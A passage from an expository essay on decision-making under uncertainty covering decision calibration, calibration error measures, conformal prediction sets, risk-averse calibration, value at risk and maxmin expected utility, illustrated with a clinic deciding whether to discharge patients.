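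The advantage of decision calibration is greater with more outcomes. Take a clinic that loses 20 when it discharges a mildly ill patient and 1,000 when it discharges a gravely ill one. It has two actions, so decision calibration divides its patients into two groups according to whether the expected loss from discharge, 20 × P(mild) + 1,000 × P(grave), is below 4. Within each group, the average forecasts of mild and grave illness have to match the frequencies. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that makes an existing forecaster decision-calibrated, and the data it needs grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. On photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

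One forecaster can serve several decision-makers if it passes the tests for each of them. A second clinic with a threshold of 0.004 would need the forecasts below 0.004 to be right on average, and likewise those above it. Serving every possible threshold is a much stronger requirement, and *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that for two outcomes it is equivalent to ordinary calibration. Less than ordinary calibration is therefore enough only when we know in advance who will use the forecasts and what their losses are.

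### Errors that the tests allow

A rule can have the best worst case and still be wrong for many patients. Suppose that all 140 ill patients among the 8,000 had a forecast of 0.03 and none had a forecast of 0.01. Then 4.7% of the 3,000 patients at 0.03 would be ill, and the clinic should keep them, which would reduce its total loss from 22,000 to 20,000. But the forecasts would pass both tests, so the clinic could not detect the problem from the test results. If it kept these patients as a precaution and the forecasts were right, its total loss would be 25,000.

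Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration holds on average over the population and should not be read as a guarantee about individual decisions. It also does not cover decision rules that use information beyond the forecast. Forecasts could satisfy decision calibration, as they could full calibration, and still assign a probability of 0.03 to the transplant patients, 12% of whom are ill.

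Errors can also cancel within a single group. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, study utility calibration, which compares the utility that forecasts imply with the utility that people actually obtain. Suppose the forecast for a group is 2% mildly ill and 1% gravely ill, so that discharge has an expected loss of 10.4. If the true figures are 12% and 0.8%, the expected loss is still 10.4, because the forecast understates mild illness and overstates grave illness by amounts that offset each other exactly. The errors cancel for this decision, but a manager planning beds for 3,000 such patients would expect 90 ill patients and get 384.

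Futami and colleagues therefore arrange the outcomes in a tree, measure the error at each branch, and then add up the errors. In the clinic example, the first branch separates well from ill, and the next separates mild illness from grave. Measuring the error at each branch would reveal the manager's problem, which a check of the clinic's total loss would miss.

In practice, no forecaster passes its tests exactly. Kiyani and colleagues show that small failures do limited harm if the forecaster is decision-calibrated. The gap between the best response's worst case and the best possible worst case grows at most in proportion to the size of the failure, the number of actions and how strongly utilities depend on the outcome. That dependence is strong for the clinic, because every ill patient missing from its count of 140 adds 100 to its loss.

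### Two experiments

Kiyani and colleagues tried their robust rule on two public datasets. One records daily bicycle rentals along with the weather and the calendar, and the decision-maker chooses how much capacity to provide. The other records house values in California, and the decision-maker chooses how much to invest. In both, the outcome y is a number between 0 and 1, and the utility of action a is 0.9 × a × y minus a cost:

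| | Available actions a | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 |
| California housing | 0.6, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 |

With these costs, the largest housing investment is never the best action, because moving from 0.75 to 0.90 gains at most 0.135 and costs 0.15. This leaves two options for the housing decision.

They trained a small neural network as the forecaster, using 60% of the data and minimising squared error. They used another 20% to work out the robust rule and the last 20% to test it. They relied on a property that this kind of training produces without extra effort, rather than making the forecaster decision-calibrated. If the network's last layer is linear and training has converged, the errors average to zero when weighted by the forecasts, which is the test h(v) = v.

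They compared the robust rule with the plug-in rule, which is the best response to the raw forecast. They did so on ordinary test data and under two artificial changes in the outcomes, one designed to be worst for each rule. The average utilities were:

| | Ordinary data | Shift worst for robust | Shift worst for plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, plug-in | 0.474 | 0.402 | 0.393 |
| Bike sharing, robust | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.412 |
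| California housing, plug-in | 0.216 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| California housing, robust | 0.207 | 0.164 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the robust rule's utility was lower than the plug-in rule's by 0.011 for bicycles and 0.009 for housing. Under the shift that was worst for the plug-in rule, the robust rule's utility was higher by 0.019 and 0.011. Someone who cares about average utility would need to expect that shift at least 37% of the time for bicycles and 45% for housing to prefer the robust rule. For someone who cares only about the worst case, the gain is small but in the direction the theory predicts.

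Both shifts preserve the calibration condition because Kiyani and colleagues searched only among shifts that pass the test h(v) = v. The experiments therefore show how much the rule gains when its assumption holds, but not what happens when a shift in the data breaks the calibration condition.

The test h(v) = v would also be of little use to the clinic. The clinic's forecasts would pass it even if 24% of patients were ill at every forecast value, so a clinic that knew only that its forecasts had passed would have to keep everyone. The test helps so little because it gives a forecast of 0.50 fifty times as much weight as one of 0.01, while the clinic's decision depends on the low forecasts.

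### Measuring miscalibration

When a forecaster fails its tests, a decision-maker wants to know how much harm the failure could do. The expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and frequencies, is a poor guide to this. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally common but the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected calibration error is 0.2. A person who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least one half loses nothing, because they would make the same choices with corrected forecasts. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 does lose, because they carry an umbrella when the forecast is 0.4 even though the true frequency of rain is only 0.2.

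Hu and Wu therefore define the Calibration Decision Loss as the most that any decision-maker could gain from having the forecasts corrected, when utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the expected calibration error is e, this loss is between e² and 2e. In the umbrella example, it is between 0.04 and 0.4.

The Calibration Decision Loss measures the right thing, but nobody can estimate it reliably from data. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives every case a slightly different probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast then occurs only once in any sample, with one outcome, so in hindsight it looks as if the decision-maker should have inferred each outcome from its forecast. However large the sample, the estimated loss is at least 1/9, although the true loss is zero.

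Another measure is the distance from the forecasts to the nearest perfectly calibrated forecasts. This distance can be estimated, but a small value does not ensure good decisions. The forecaster described earlier gives 0.499 to cases in which the event never happens and 0.501 to cases in which it always does. If the forecaster swaps the two numbers, the distance is still only 0.001, because a constant forecast of 0.5 would be calibrated. But a person who uses 0.5 as the threshold for acting is now wrong every time.

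*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Cutoff Calibration Error. This is the largest difference, over all intervals of forecasts, between the actual and predicted number of events, divided by the total number of cases. If it is small, a decision-maker with two actions can't gain much by moving their threshold. They might still gain from a rule that isn't a threshold, such as carrying an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but Rossellini and colleagues argue that nobody would use such a rule.

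Bairaktari and colleagues object that this misses some real errors, including those of a forecaster who is overconfident in both directions. They keep the comparison with every possible rule, but have the decision-maker first round the forecast to a coarser scale, so that many cases share each value, and then take the best response. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, determines how coarse the scale should be. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and claims that it too can be estimated and is useful for decisions.

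The main candidates compare as follows, where T is the number of cases in the sample:

| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration Decision Loss | Little to gain from any other use of the forecasts | Does not shrink as T grows |
| Cutoff Calibration Error | Little to gain from moving a threshold | About 1/√T |
| Expected calibration error of rounded forecasts | Little to gain from any other use, if the decision-maker rounds too | About 1/∛T |
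| Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss | The same | About (log T)/√T |

For 10,000 cases, 1/√T is 0.01 and 1/∛T is about 0.05, but these rates leave out constants that can be large. For 10,000 cases at 95% confidence, the bound that Rossellini and colleagues prove is about 0.22. It holds for any population, but the actual error would usually be much smaller.

Even a precise estimate may be of little use for a decision in which one error causes a very large loss. Bairaktari and colleagues guarantee that the avoidable loss is at most four times their measure when utilities range from 0 to 1. The clinic's losses range from 0 to 100, so a value of 0.01 would allow an avoidable loss of up to 4 per patient, which is what the clinic would lose by keeping everyone and ignoring the forecasts.

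The clinic is better off checking the forecasts at its own threshold. By counting the ill patients among the 8,000 it would discharge, it can check whether the forecast total of 140 is right to within about 23. An error of that size would change its loss by 0.23 per patient. A general measure is more useful to a forecaster who does not know who will use the forecasts.

### What can a clinic promise one patient?

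All of these guarantees are averages over groups, but a patient would rather know that 0.03 is right for her. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, studied when a forecaster can guarantee calibration for each individual, using forecasts of a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. Such a forecast is individually calibrated if, for each person separately, the outcome falls below the forecast's median half the time, below its 90th percentile nine times in ten, and so on.

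No finite dataset can verify this for an ordinary forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same person. Zhao, Ma and Ermon assume that no two people have exactly the same characteristics. They prove that if a test ever approves such a forecaster, there is another possible population in which the forecaster is badly wrong for practically everyone and the test approves it at least as often. In the clinic, each patient at 0.03 might have a 3% chance of illness, or 3% of them might be certain to be ill and the others certain to be well, because of some combination of characteristics that no earlier patient shared. The clinic observes each patient once, so its records would look the same either way.

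Individual calibration becomes possible if the forecaster randomises its forecasts, so that those for any one person are too high as often as they are too low. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a doctor with one forecast for one patient still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low. The same patient could also receive different forecasts on different occasions, and averaging them would destroy the property. Randomising did help in a simulation in which a bank lent to customers who exploited its mistakes, because a randomised forecaster has no systematic mistake to exploit.

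A clinic can also ask for calibration within groups it can name, which fall between the whole population and the individual. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) considers a hospital risk score that has to be calibrated within many groups at once, a property called multicalibration. Recalibrating each group separately doesn't work when the groups overlap, since an elderly transplant patient would get one score as elderly and another as a transplant patient. The paper's algorithm gives every patient a single fixed score. The number of cases it needs grows with the variety of groups and with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many cases.

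The clinic has records of 300 transplant patients with a forecast of 0.03, enough to show that the forecast is too low for them. Of these patients, 36 were ill, so their risk is between about 0.08 and 0.16 with a 95% margin of error, well above the threshold of 0.04. The clinic can tell such a patient how often transplant patients with the same forecast have been ill. If she also has a rare condition that nobody else in the records has, the clinic can only give her the frequency in a larger group, which may differ from her in ways that affect her risk.

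## What must a forecast supply to guarantee a result with high probability?

A clinic that minimises its average loss may still have many patients who do badly. It may prefer a result it can rely on in at least 95% of cases, and accept that the other 5%, its risk level, could turn out worse.

The value at risk of an action is the highest utility that the action reaches or exceeds with at least a stated probability, here 95%. For the patient with a forecast of 0.03, discharge has a utility of 0 with 97% probability and −100 otherwise, so its value at risk is 0. Keeping the patient always has a utility of −4, so its value at risk is −4. A clinic that chooses the action with the highest value at risk therefore discharges the patient. If the clinic instead sets a risk level of 2%, which requires 98% probability, the value at risk of discharge falls to −100 and the clinic keeps the patient.

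The clinic can reach the same decisions from a prediction set, whose coverage is the probability that it contains the true outcome. Under the max-min rule, the clinic finds each action's worst utility over the outcomes in the set and takes the action whose worst utility is highest. For this patient, the set {well} has 97% coverage, and the max-min action is discharge, with a worst utility of 0. If the clinic needs 98% coverage, the set must be {well, ill}. Discharge then has a worst utility of −100, so the clinic keeps the patient.

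### From coverage to a guarantee

Suppose a prediction set has 95% coverage and the clinic takes the max-min action. Let v be that action's worst utility within the set. The true outcome is in the set with at least 95% probability, so the clinic gets at least v with at least that probability. In their paper on conformal prediction, Kiyani and colleagues call v a utility certificate. They also prove that if coverage is all the clinic knows, no other rule based on the set has a better worst case when the risk level is below 50%.

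A well-chosen set can give as strong a guarantee as a full forecast, even though it contains less information. Simeone proves this by taking the action with the highest value at risk, w, and forming the set of all outcomes under which that action has a utility of at least w. By the definition of value at risk, these outcomes have a total probability of at least 95%, so the set has the required coverage. The action's worst utility within the set is at least w, so the max-min action has a certificate of at least w. The certificate can't be higher, because the max-min action would then have a value at risk above w, the highest available.

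A set with enough coverage can still give a worse certificate than another set would. Suppose a patient is well with probability 0.91, mildly ill with probability 0.04 and gravely ill with probability 0.05. Discharging the patient has utility 0 if the patient is well, −2 if the illness is mild and −1,000 if it is grave, while keeping the patient always has utility −4. A method that adds the most likely outcomes first until it reaches 95% coverage would produce the set {well, grave}, and the clinic would keep the patient with a certificate of −4. The set {well, mild} also reaches 95% coverage, and it lets the clinic discharge the patient with a certificate of −2. The second set is better for a clinic that cares only about value at risk, even though it leaves out the most harmful outcome.

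A fully calibrated forecast would serve this clinic as well as a set. As with Buchak's rule, it gives the right distribution of utilities for every action within each forecast group, so the value at risk that the clinic calculates from it is correct for that group. Decision calibration would not be enough, because at a risk level of 2% the clinic discharges only the patients whose forecast is 0.01, and forecasts that are right on average for everyone below 0.04 may be wrong for those patients.

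Prediction sets need less data than full calibration, which is impractical to check when there are many outcomes. A clinic can build prediction sets with 95% coverage from a few hundred cases, however many outcomes there are.

### How conformal prediction obtains coverage

The usual method is conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes its common "split" version. The clinic sets aside some cases not used to fit the forecaster. It scores each case, with higher scores for worse forecasts, such as 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. It then chooses a threshold near the 95th percentile of these scores. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

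To see why this works, suppose there are 99 held-out cases and the threshold is the 95th smallest of their scores. If the new patient is like the others, the patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no higher than the threshold and the set contains the true outcome.

This argument works for any forecaster, calibrated or not, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A change in the clinic's patients can break this condition. With fewer than 19 held-out cases, the method can reach 95% coverage only by including every outcome. The clinic would tolerate a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 at a probability of 0.000004, and for that risk level the minimum is 249,999 cases. Conformal prediction therefore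 doesn't remove the difficulty of very rare failures.

The coverage is also only an average over patients. Suppose the clinic uses its 10,000 past patients as held-out cases and asks for 95% coverage. The threshold is the 9,501st smallest score, which is 0.50, and the sets are as follows:

| Forecast of illness | Patients | Prediction set | Coverage in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | well | 99% |
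| 0.03 | 3,000 | well | 97% |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | well | 90% |
| 0.50 | 400 | well, ill | 100% |

The average coverage is 97%, which is above the target because many patients share the same score. But patients with a score of 0.10 have only 90% coverage. A clinic that follows the max-min rule discharges them, although one in ten is ill, and its total loss is 31,600. If the clinic instead chose the best response to the same forecasts, its total loss would be 22,000.

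Coverage for every individual patient is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers occasionally overlook this and describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A clinic can ask for 95% coverage within groups it names in advance, but this takes more data.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Ordinary conformal sets do not depend on what the clinic can do or what its errors cost. Kiyani and colleagues designed Risk-Averse Calibration to choose the sets with the highest average certificate among those with the required average coverage. It has four steps:

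1. For each patient and each level of coverage, use the forecast to find the action with the highest utility that it reaches with that probability. This utility is the certificate for that level.
2. Choose a number β, the weight on coverage. Give each patient the level of coverage that maximises the certificate plus β times the coverage.
3. Use held-out cases to find the lowest β at which the sets contain the true outcome often enough. To allow for the new patient, repeat this for each outcome they might have, counting them as an extra case, and keep the outcome if it falls within the set at the resulting β.
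4. Take the max-min action over the final set.

Poor forecasts produce low certificates, but the clinic still achieves them at the stated rate as long as the cases are exchangeable.

In the clinic example, the second step gives a patient with a probability of illness p either the set {well}, with coverage 1 − p and a certificate of 0, or the set {well, ill}, with coverage 1 and a certificate of −4. The larger set is better when β × p is more than 4. This is the clinic's original rule for keeping a patient, with β in place of the loss of 100 for a missed illness. Risk-Averse Calibration is therefore a best response in this example, but with a different loss, which the method sets so that the clinic meets its risk level.

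At a risk level of 2%, β has to be just above 40 (leaving aside the small correction for the new patient). The clinic discharges the patients at 0.01 and 0.03 and keeps the others, as it did when it minimised its average loss. The patient at 0.03 goes home because the guarantee is an average over all patients. If the 2% risk level applied to each forecast separately, the clinic would have kept that patient.

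Of the 10,000 patients, 500 are ill, so at a risk level of 5% the clinic can discharge everyone and give each patient a certificate of 0, the highest possible. The certificates are correct in 95% of cases, but the clinic has sent home even the 400 patients who had a 50% chance of being ill. Its total loss is 50,000, which is worse than if it had kept everyone.

### Tests on X-rays and films

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of chest X-rays with four labels. They trained an image classifier on 70% of the images, used 10% to calibrate the decision rules and tested them on the remaining 20%. They drew up a table of utilities with help from AI:

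| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

In one experiment, the best response to a decision-calibrated forecast took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-Averse Calibration at a risk level of 2% took no action in under 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of the best response.

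Much of this result comes from the table of utilities, so it is weaker evidence against acting on calibrated probabilities than it looks. Suppose that only "normal" and "COVID-19" are possible, and that COVID-19 has probability p. The expected utility is 10(1 − p) for taking no action and 4(1 − p) + 8p for testing. Testing is better only when p is above 6/14, or about 43%. Antibiotics and quarantine don't beat taking no action below that point either. Someone who accepts this table should therefore take no action for a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19.

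Few doctors would accept that, so a defender of expected utility can argue that the table's utilities are wrong. If taking no action for a COVID-19 patient had a utility of −90 instead of 0, testing would be better when the probability of COVID-19 was above about 6%, and the best response to the same forecasts would miss far fewer cases. A fairer comparison would adjust the table until both methods missed the same number of COVID-19 cases, then compare their average utilities. In the clinic's two-outcome problem, that comparison would show no difference.

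The second test used film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. At a risk level of 5%, Risk-Averse Calibration made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user had rated 1 or 2 than the best response did, and its average utility was 15% lower. The same objection applies. If a film has a 40% chance of a rating of 1 and a 60% chance of a 5, recommending it has an expected utility of 0.4. If a bad recommendation would also lose the company the user's trust, the loss is larger than the 2 in the table. With a loss of 4, the expected utility is −0.4 and the best response is not to recommend the film.

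The experiments support Risk-Averse Calibration over other ways of forming prediction sets. In both tests, it had higher certificates than three other conformal methods at every risk level, and higher average utility. It also suits people who find it easier to name an acceptable rate of bad results than to put a number on the harm. However, that rate is an average over all cases, as the example of the clinic that discharged everyone shows.

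### When the quantile rule is less cautious

Choosing the action with the highest value at risk is a quantile rule, which compares one point in each action's distribution of utilities. How cautious the choice is depends on how often a bad result occurs, not on how bad it is. If the clinic applies the rule to each forecast separately, it discharges a patient whenever the probability of illness is no higher than the risk level. With a risk level of 5%, it discharges a patient with a 3% probability of illness even if missing the illness lowers utility by 1,000. A clinic that maximised expected utility would keep the patient in that case.

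Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by asking for the lowest worst-case expected loss. Suppose the clinic knows only that the outcome is in the set with at least 95% probability. Consider an action whose worst loss is L_in for outcomes inside the set and L_out for outcomes outside it. If L_out is the larger, the worst possible distribution puts 95% of the probability on the worst outcome inside and 5% on the worst outcome outside. The expected loss is then

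0.95 × L_in + 0.05 × L_out = L_in + 0.05 × (L_out − L_in).

If L_out is not larger, the worst distribution puts all the probability inside the set, and the expected loss is L_in. The worst-case expected loss is therefore the worst loss inside the set plus 5% of any excess loss outside it. With the set {well}, discharge has a loss of 0 inside and 100 outside, so its worst-case expected loss is 5. Keeping the patient gives 4, so the clinic keeps them.

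The clinic is more cautious here because it has less information. Its calibrated forecast puts the probability of illness at 3%, but from the set it knows only that the probability is at most 5%. If the clinic knew that the set {well} had 97% coverage for these patients, the same formula would give 3 for discharge and it would send them home. With only the 95% figure, it keeps every patient whose set is {well}, as well as those whose set is {well, ill}, and its total loss is 40,000. Wang and Dobriban's full method reduces this problem by using the forecast to vary the required coverage from case to case. With accurate forecasts, the clinic would then return to the best response and its loss of 22,000.

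The derivation also assumes 95% coverage for every patient, but the sets a clinic can construct have it only on average. In the table of conformal sets, the set {well} covered only 90% of the patients at 0.10. If keeping a patient meant a loss of 6, a clinic using the formula would discharge these patients because the formula puts the loss from discharge at no more than 5, but the actual average loss would be 10. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments, in which their method made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule and best response, especially when errors outside the set caused very large losses.

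A different remedy is to replace value at risk with conditional value at risk, which is the average utility over a stated worst fraction of cases. If the clinic discharges patients at 0.03, the worst 5% consist of the 3% who are ill and another 2% who are well. Their average loss is (3 × 100 + 2 × 0)/5 = 60, so the clinic keeps the patient. For this patient, the measures compare as follows:

| Loss that the clinic compares with 4 for keeping | Missed illness costs 100 | Missed illness costs 1,000 |
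|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 3 | 30 |
| Value at risk, 5% level | 0 | 0 |
| Value at risk, 2% level | 100 | 1,000 |
| Worst expected loss given 95% coverage | 5 | 50 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 60 | 600 |

Conditional value at risk takes account of the size of the loss but can be extremely cautious. At the 5% level, the clinic would keep anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of illness. It would do the same if it minimised expected loss with the loss from a missed illness set at 2,000, so a clinic that wants that much caution can put 2,000 in its table of losses.

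*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) compares value at risk with conditional value at risk in simulations of a radio transmitter. The transmitter must aim a beam at a phone whose direction is uncertain by 3 degrees either way. At a risk level of 30%, both rules aim near the middle when the two errors are about equally likely. Once the probability of one error reaches 70%, the value-at-risk rule abruptly aims at that side and ignores the other, whereas the conditional-value-at-risk rule shifts its aim gradually.

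In a more realistic simulation set in Munich, Farzaneh and Simeone required the average loss in the worst 20% of cases to be at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. Risk-Averse Calibration exceeded this limit in 53.4% of 500 trials, and their own method never did. Risk-Averse Calibration has no rule for limiting losses when the outcome falls outside its prediction set, so this result reflects a difference in aims more than a fault in the method.

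### Guarantees for the action taken

A guarantee that averages over all patients can hold even when those who receive a particular action have a high rate of bad results. At a risk level of 2%, the clinic can have 200 bad results among its 10,000 patients. The result of keeping a patient never falls short of its certificate, so all 200 can be among the patients it sends home. The clinic can discharge everyone with a forecast of 0.01 or 0.03, of whom 140 are ill, and another 600 patients with a forecast of 0.10, of whom 60 are ill. Then 2.3% of the discharged patients are ill, although the guarantee holds overall.

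*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately among the cases that receive each action. The clinic could then discharge only 250 of the patients with a forecast of 0.10. It would discharge 8,250 patients in total, of whom 165, or exactly 2%, are ill. The requirement doesn't stop the clinic with a 5% risk level from discharging everyone, because 5% of those patients are ill and the guarantee is still met.

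The stronger guarantee is harder to achieve efficiently. The prediction sets determine which patients receive an action, and they must also provide coverage for exactly those patients. Zhu and colleagues prove that their optimal sets always give a policy with the required guarantee, but a policy chosen without using sets might have a higher average certificate. The earlier result that a well-chosen set loses nothing therefore doesn't extend to this guarantee.

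On the chest X-rays at a risk level of 5%, the new method was the only one to reach the target for every action. It chose quarantine in 2.72% of cases, while Risk-Averse Calibration and the other methods never did. Its average certificate was slightly lower than that of Risk-Averse Calibration, and the average set grew only from 3.25 to 3.37 of the four conditions. Sets this large can still be useful because a doctor doesn't need to rule out any condition to order additional testing, which has a utility of at least 4 whatever the patient has.

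All of these methods assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome. That is reasonable if the clinic asks whether a patient is already ill, but not if it asks whether they will recover under one of two drugs. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) shows that 95% coverage for each drug separately is not enough. Suppose each drug's set wrongly predicts recovery for 5% of patients, a different 5% for each drug. A doctor who always chooses the drug with the more promising set may give both groups the drug whose set is wrong for them, so the sets fail for 10% of her patients. Zheng and Jin instead require that the set for the chosen drug contain the outcome in 95% of cases. They prove that under this requirement, a decision-maker who wants a high-probability guarantee is again no worse off relying on well-chosen sets.

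### Relying on someone else's guarantee

A decision-maker may receive a recommendation and a guarantee without seeing the forecasts behind them. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, study an analyst who recommends an action and states an upper bound on its loss that holds with 95% probability. The unknown is a fixed quantity, such as the benefit to children of moving to a certain neighbourhood, and the probability is over the data that the analyst might have collected. They prove that the analyst can match or improve any such bound by taking a 95% confidence set for the unknown quantity and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. As with prediction sets, the values for which the stated bound holds form a set with 95% coverage, and choosing the best action for that set gives a bound at least as tight.

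Andrews and Chen then ask what the guarantee is worth to someone who cares about expected loss. Suppose that losses range from 0 to 1 and that a safe default has a known loss C. The decision-maker follows the recommendation only if its stated bound is no higher than C. If the bound is correct, the loss is at most C. It fails with at most 5% probability, and the loss can then be as high as 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

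C + 0.05 × (1 − C).

For the clinic, whose losses range from 0 to 100, the safe default of keeping the patient has a loss of 4. The limit on the expected loss is 4 + 0.05 × 96 = 8.8, more than twice the loss of the default. To keep the expected loss below 5, the clinic would need an analyst whose bounds fail no more than about 1% of the time. The calculation also requires a known maximum loss, because a 5% chance of an unlimited loss puts no upper limit on the expected loss. Andrews and Chen develop a different kind of certificate for that case.

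Prediction sets can also be hard for people to interpret. Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. A doctor who sees {well, ill} can't tell whether the probability of illness is 10% or 90%. She can use the max-min rule to avoid the worst result, but to choose the action with the lowest average loss she needs more information, such as a calibrated probability. Given only the set, she might treat both outcomes as equally likely, or use it only to check a diagnosis she has already made.

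Hullman and colleagues accept that prediction sets can be useful. They grant that worst-case reasoning may be sensible in medical decisions and that a short list can direct a busy doctor's attention. In one experiment they cite, people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the prediction set. They argue that researchers should study how people use sets instead of assuming that higher coverage leads to better decisions.

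Hullman and colleagues also stress that a doctor often has information that the model lacks, which limits prediction sets as well as probabilities. Among patients with a forecast of 0.03, the set {well} has 97% coverage overall but only 88% for the transplant patients.

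## What does a worst-case rule over several probability models require?

A clinic may also doubt its probabilities. If its five models give a patient's risk of illness as 0.01 to 0.10, and it has no reason to trust one model over another, it can judge each action by its highest expected loss under any of the models. For discharge, that is 0.10 × 100 = 10. Keeping the patient has a loss of 4 under every model, so the clinic keeps the patient.

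The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many sensible people choose in a similar way. One of his examples is the urn described earlier, with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose that someone draws one marble, and that a bet pays $100 if the marble has a winning colour:

| Winning colours | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
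|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of blue fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3. Buchak's theory doesn't explain them either, because when all bets have the same prize, her rule also favours the one more likely to win. A rule that compares each bet's lowest chance of winning across the models fits both choices.

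Ellsberg also described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion, whichever colour wins.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its standard form in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). With C as the set of probability distributions, the decision-maker chooses the action a that achieves

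max over a of [ min over p in C of Σ p(y) u(a, y) ].

They derived the rule from assumptions about a person's preferences. The distinctive assumption is that hedging does no harm, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two bets considers a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black from the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to choose the colour, which gives them a 1/2 probability of winning whatever the urn contains.

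Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem describes how someone with these preferences behaves. The set C represents that person's attitude, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that C contains the right probabilities.

### What the set must contain

If the true distribution is in the set, the rule guarantees that an action's real expected utility is no lower than the minimum the decision-maker calculated for it, because that minimum covers every distribution in the set.

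The set of all possible distributions always contains the true one, but a clinic that uses this set keeps everyone and loses 40,000. A useful set therefore contains the true distribution and is no wider than the evidence warrants.

A set of probabilities can include a calibrated forecast and still exclude the true risk for some patients. Suppose the five models give the range 0.01 to 0.10 for all 3,000 patients whose average forecast is 0.03. That average is calibrated, but the 300 transplant patients among them have a risk of 0.12, which is higher than any model gives. The clinic calculates a worst expected loss of 10 from discharging them, but the true expected loss is 12. It still decides correctly when the loss from keeping a patient is 4. If that loss were 11, the clinic would discharge them and incur an expected loss greater than the worst case it calculated.

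The same set of models is too wide for a clinic that cares about its average loss over all 3,000 patients. The clinic's records show that about 3% of them are ill, but the worst-case rule doesn't use that average. If the clinic keeps every patient because one model gives a 0.10 probability of illness, it loses 12,000, compared with 9,000 if it keeps none.

Simeone treats calibration and credal sets as answers to different problems. Calibration helps someone who is given a fixed forecaster decide whether to act on its predictions, while a credal set lets someone with limited data allow for all the possibilities the data leave open.

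Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, show one way to build such a set. They keep every distribution that makes the observed cases at least α times as likely as the best-fitting distribution does, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence in large samples, the clinic would get these sets:

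| Similar patients on record | Of whom ill | Probabilities in the set | Worst expected loss of discharge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 0.015 to 0.053 | 5.3 | Keep |
| 3,000 | 90 | 0.024 to 0.036 | 3.6 | Discharge |

The best estimate is 0.03 in both rows, and only the amount of evidence differs. For a new patient, Löhr and colleagues weight each past case by its similarity to that patient, so the set is wider for unusual patients. They leave open whether such sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

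### Conditional value at risk needs only one forecast

Conditional value at risk, the average result over a stated worst fraction of cases, is also a worst case over a set of distributions. It differs from the rule above because a single forecast p determines the whole set. For the worst 5% of cases, the set contains every distribution q that gives each outcome at most 1/0.05 = 20 times its forecast probability:

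conditional value at risk = max of Σ q(y) × loss(a, y), subject to q(y) ≤ 20 × p(y) for every outcome y.

For the patient at 0.03, the worst such q raises the probability of illness to 0.6. The expected loss from discharge is then 0.6 × 100 = 60, the same as the clinic gets by averaging over the worst 5% of cases.

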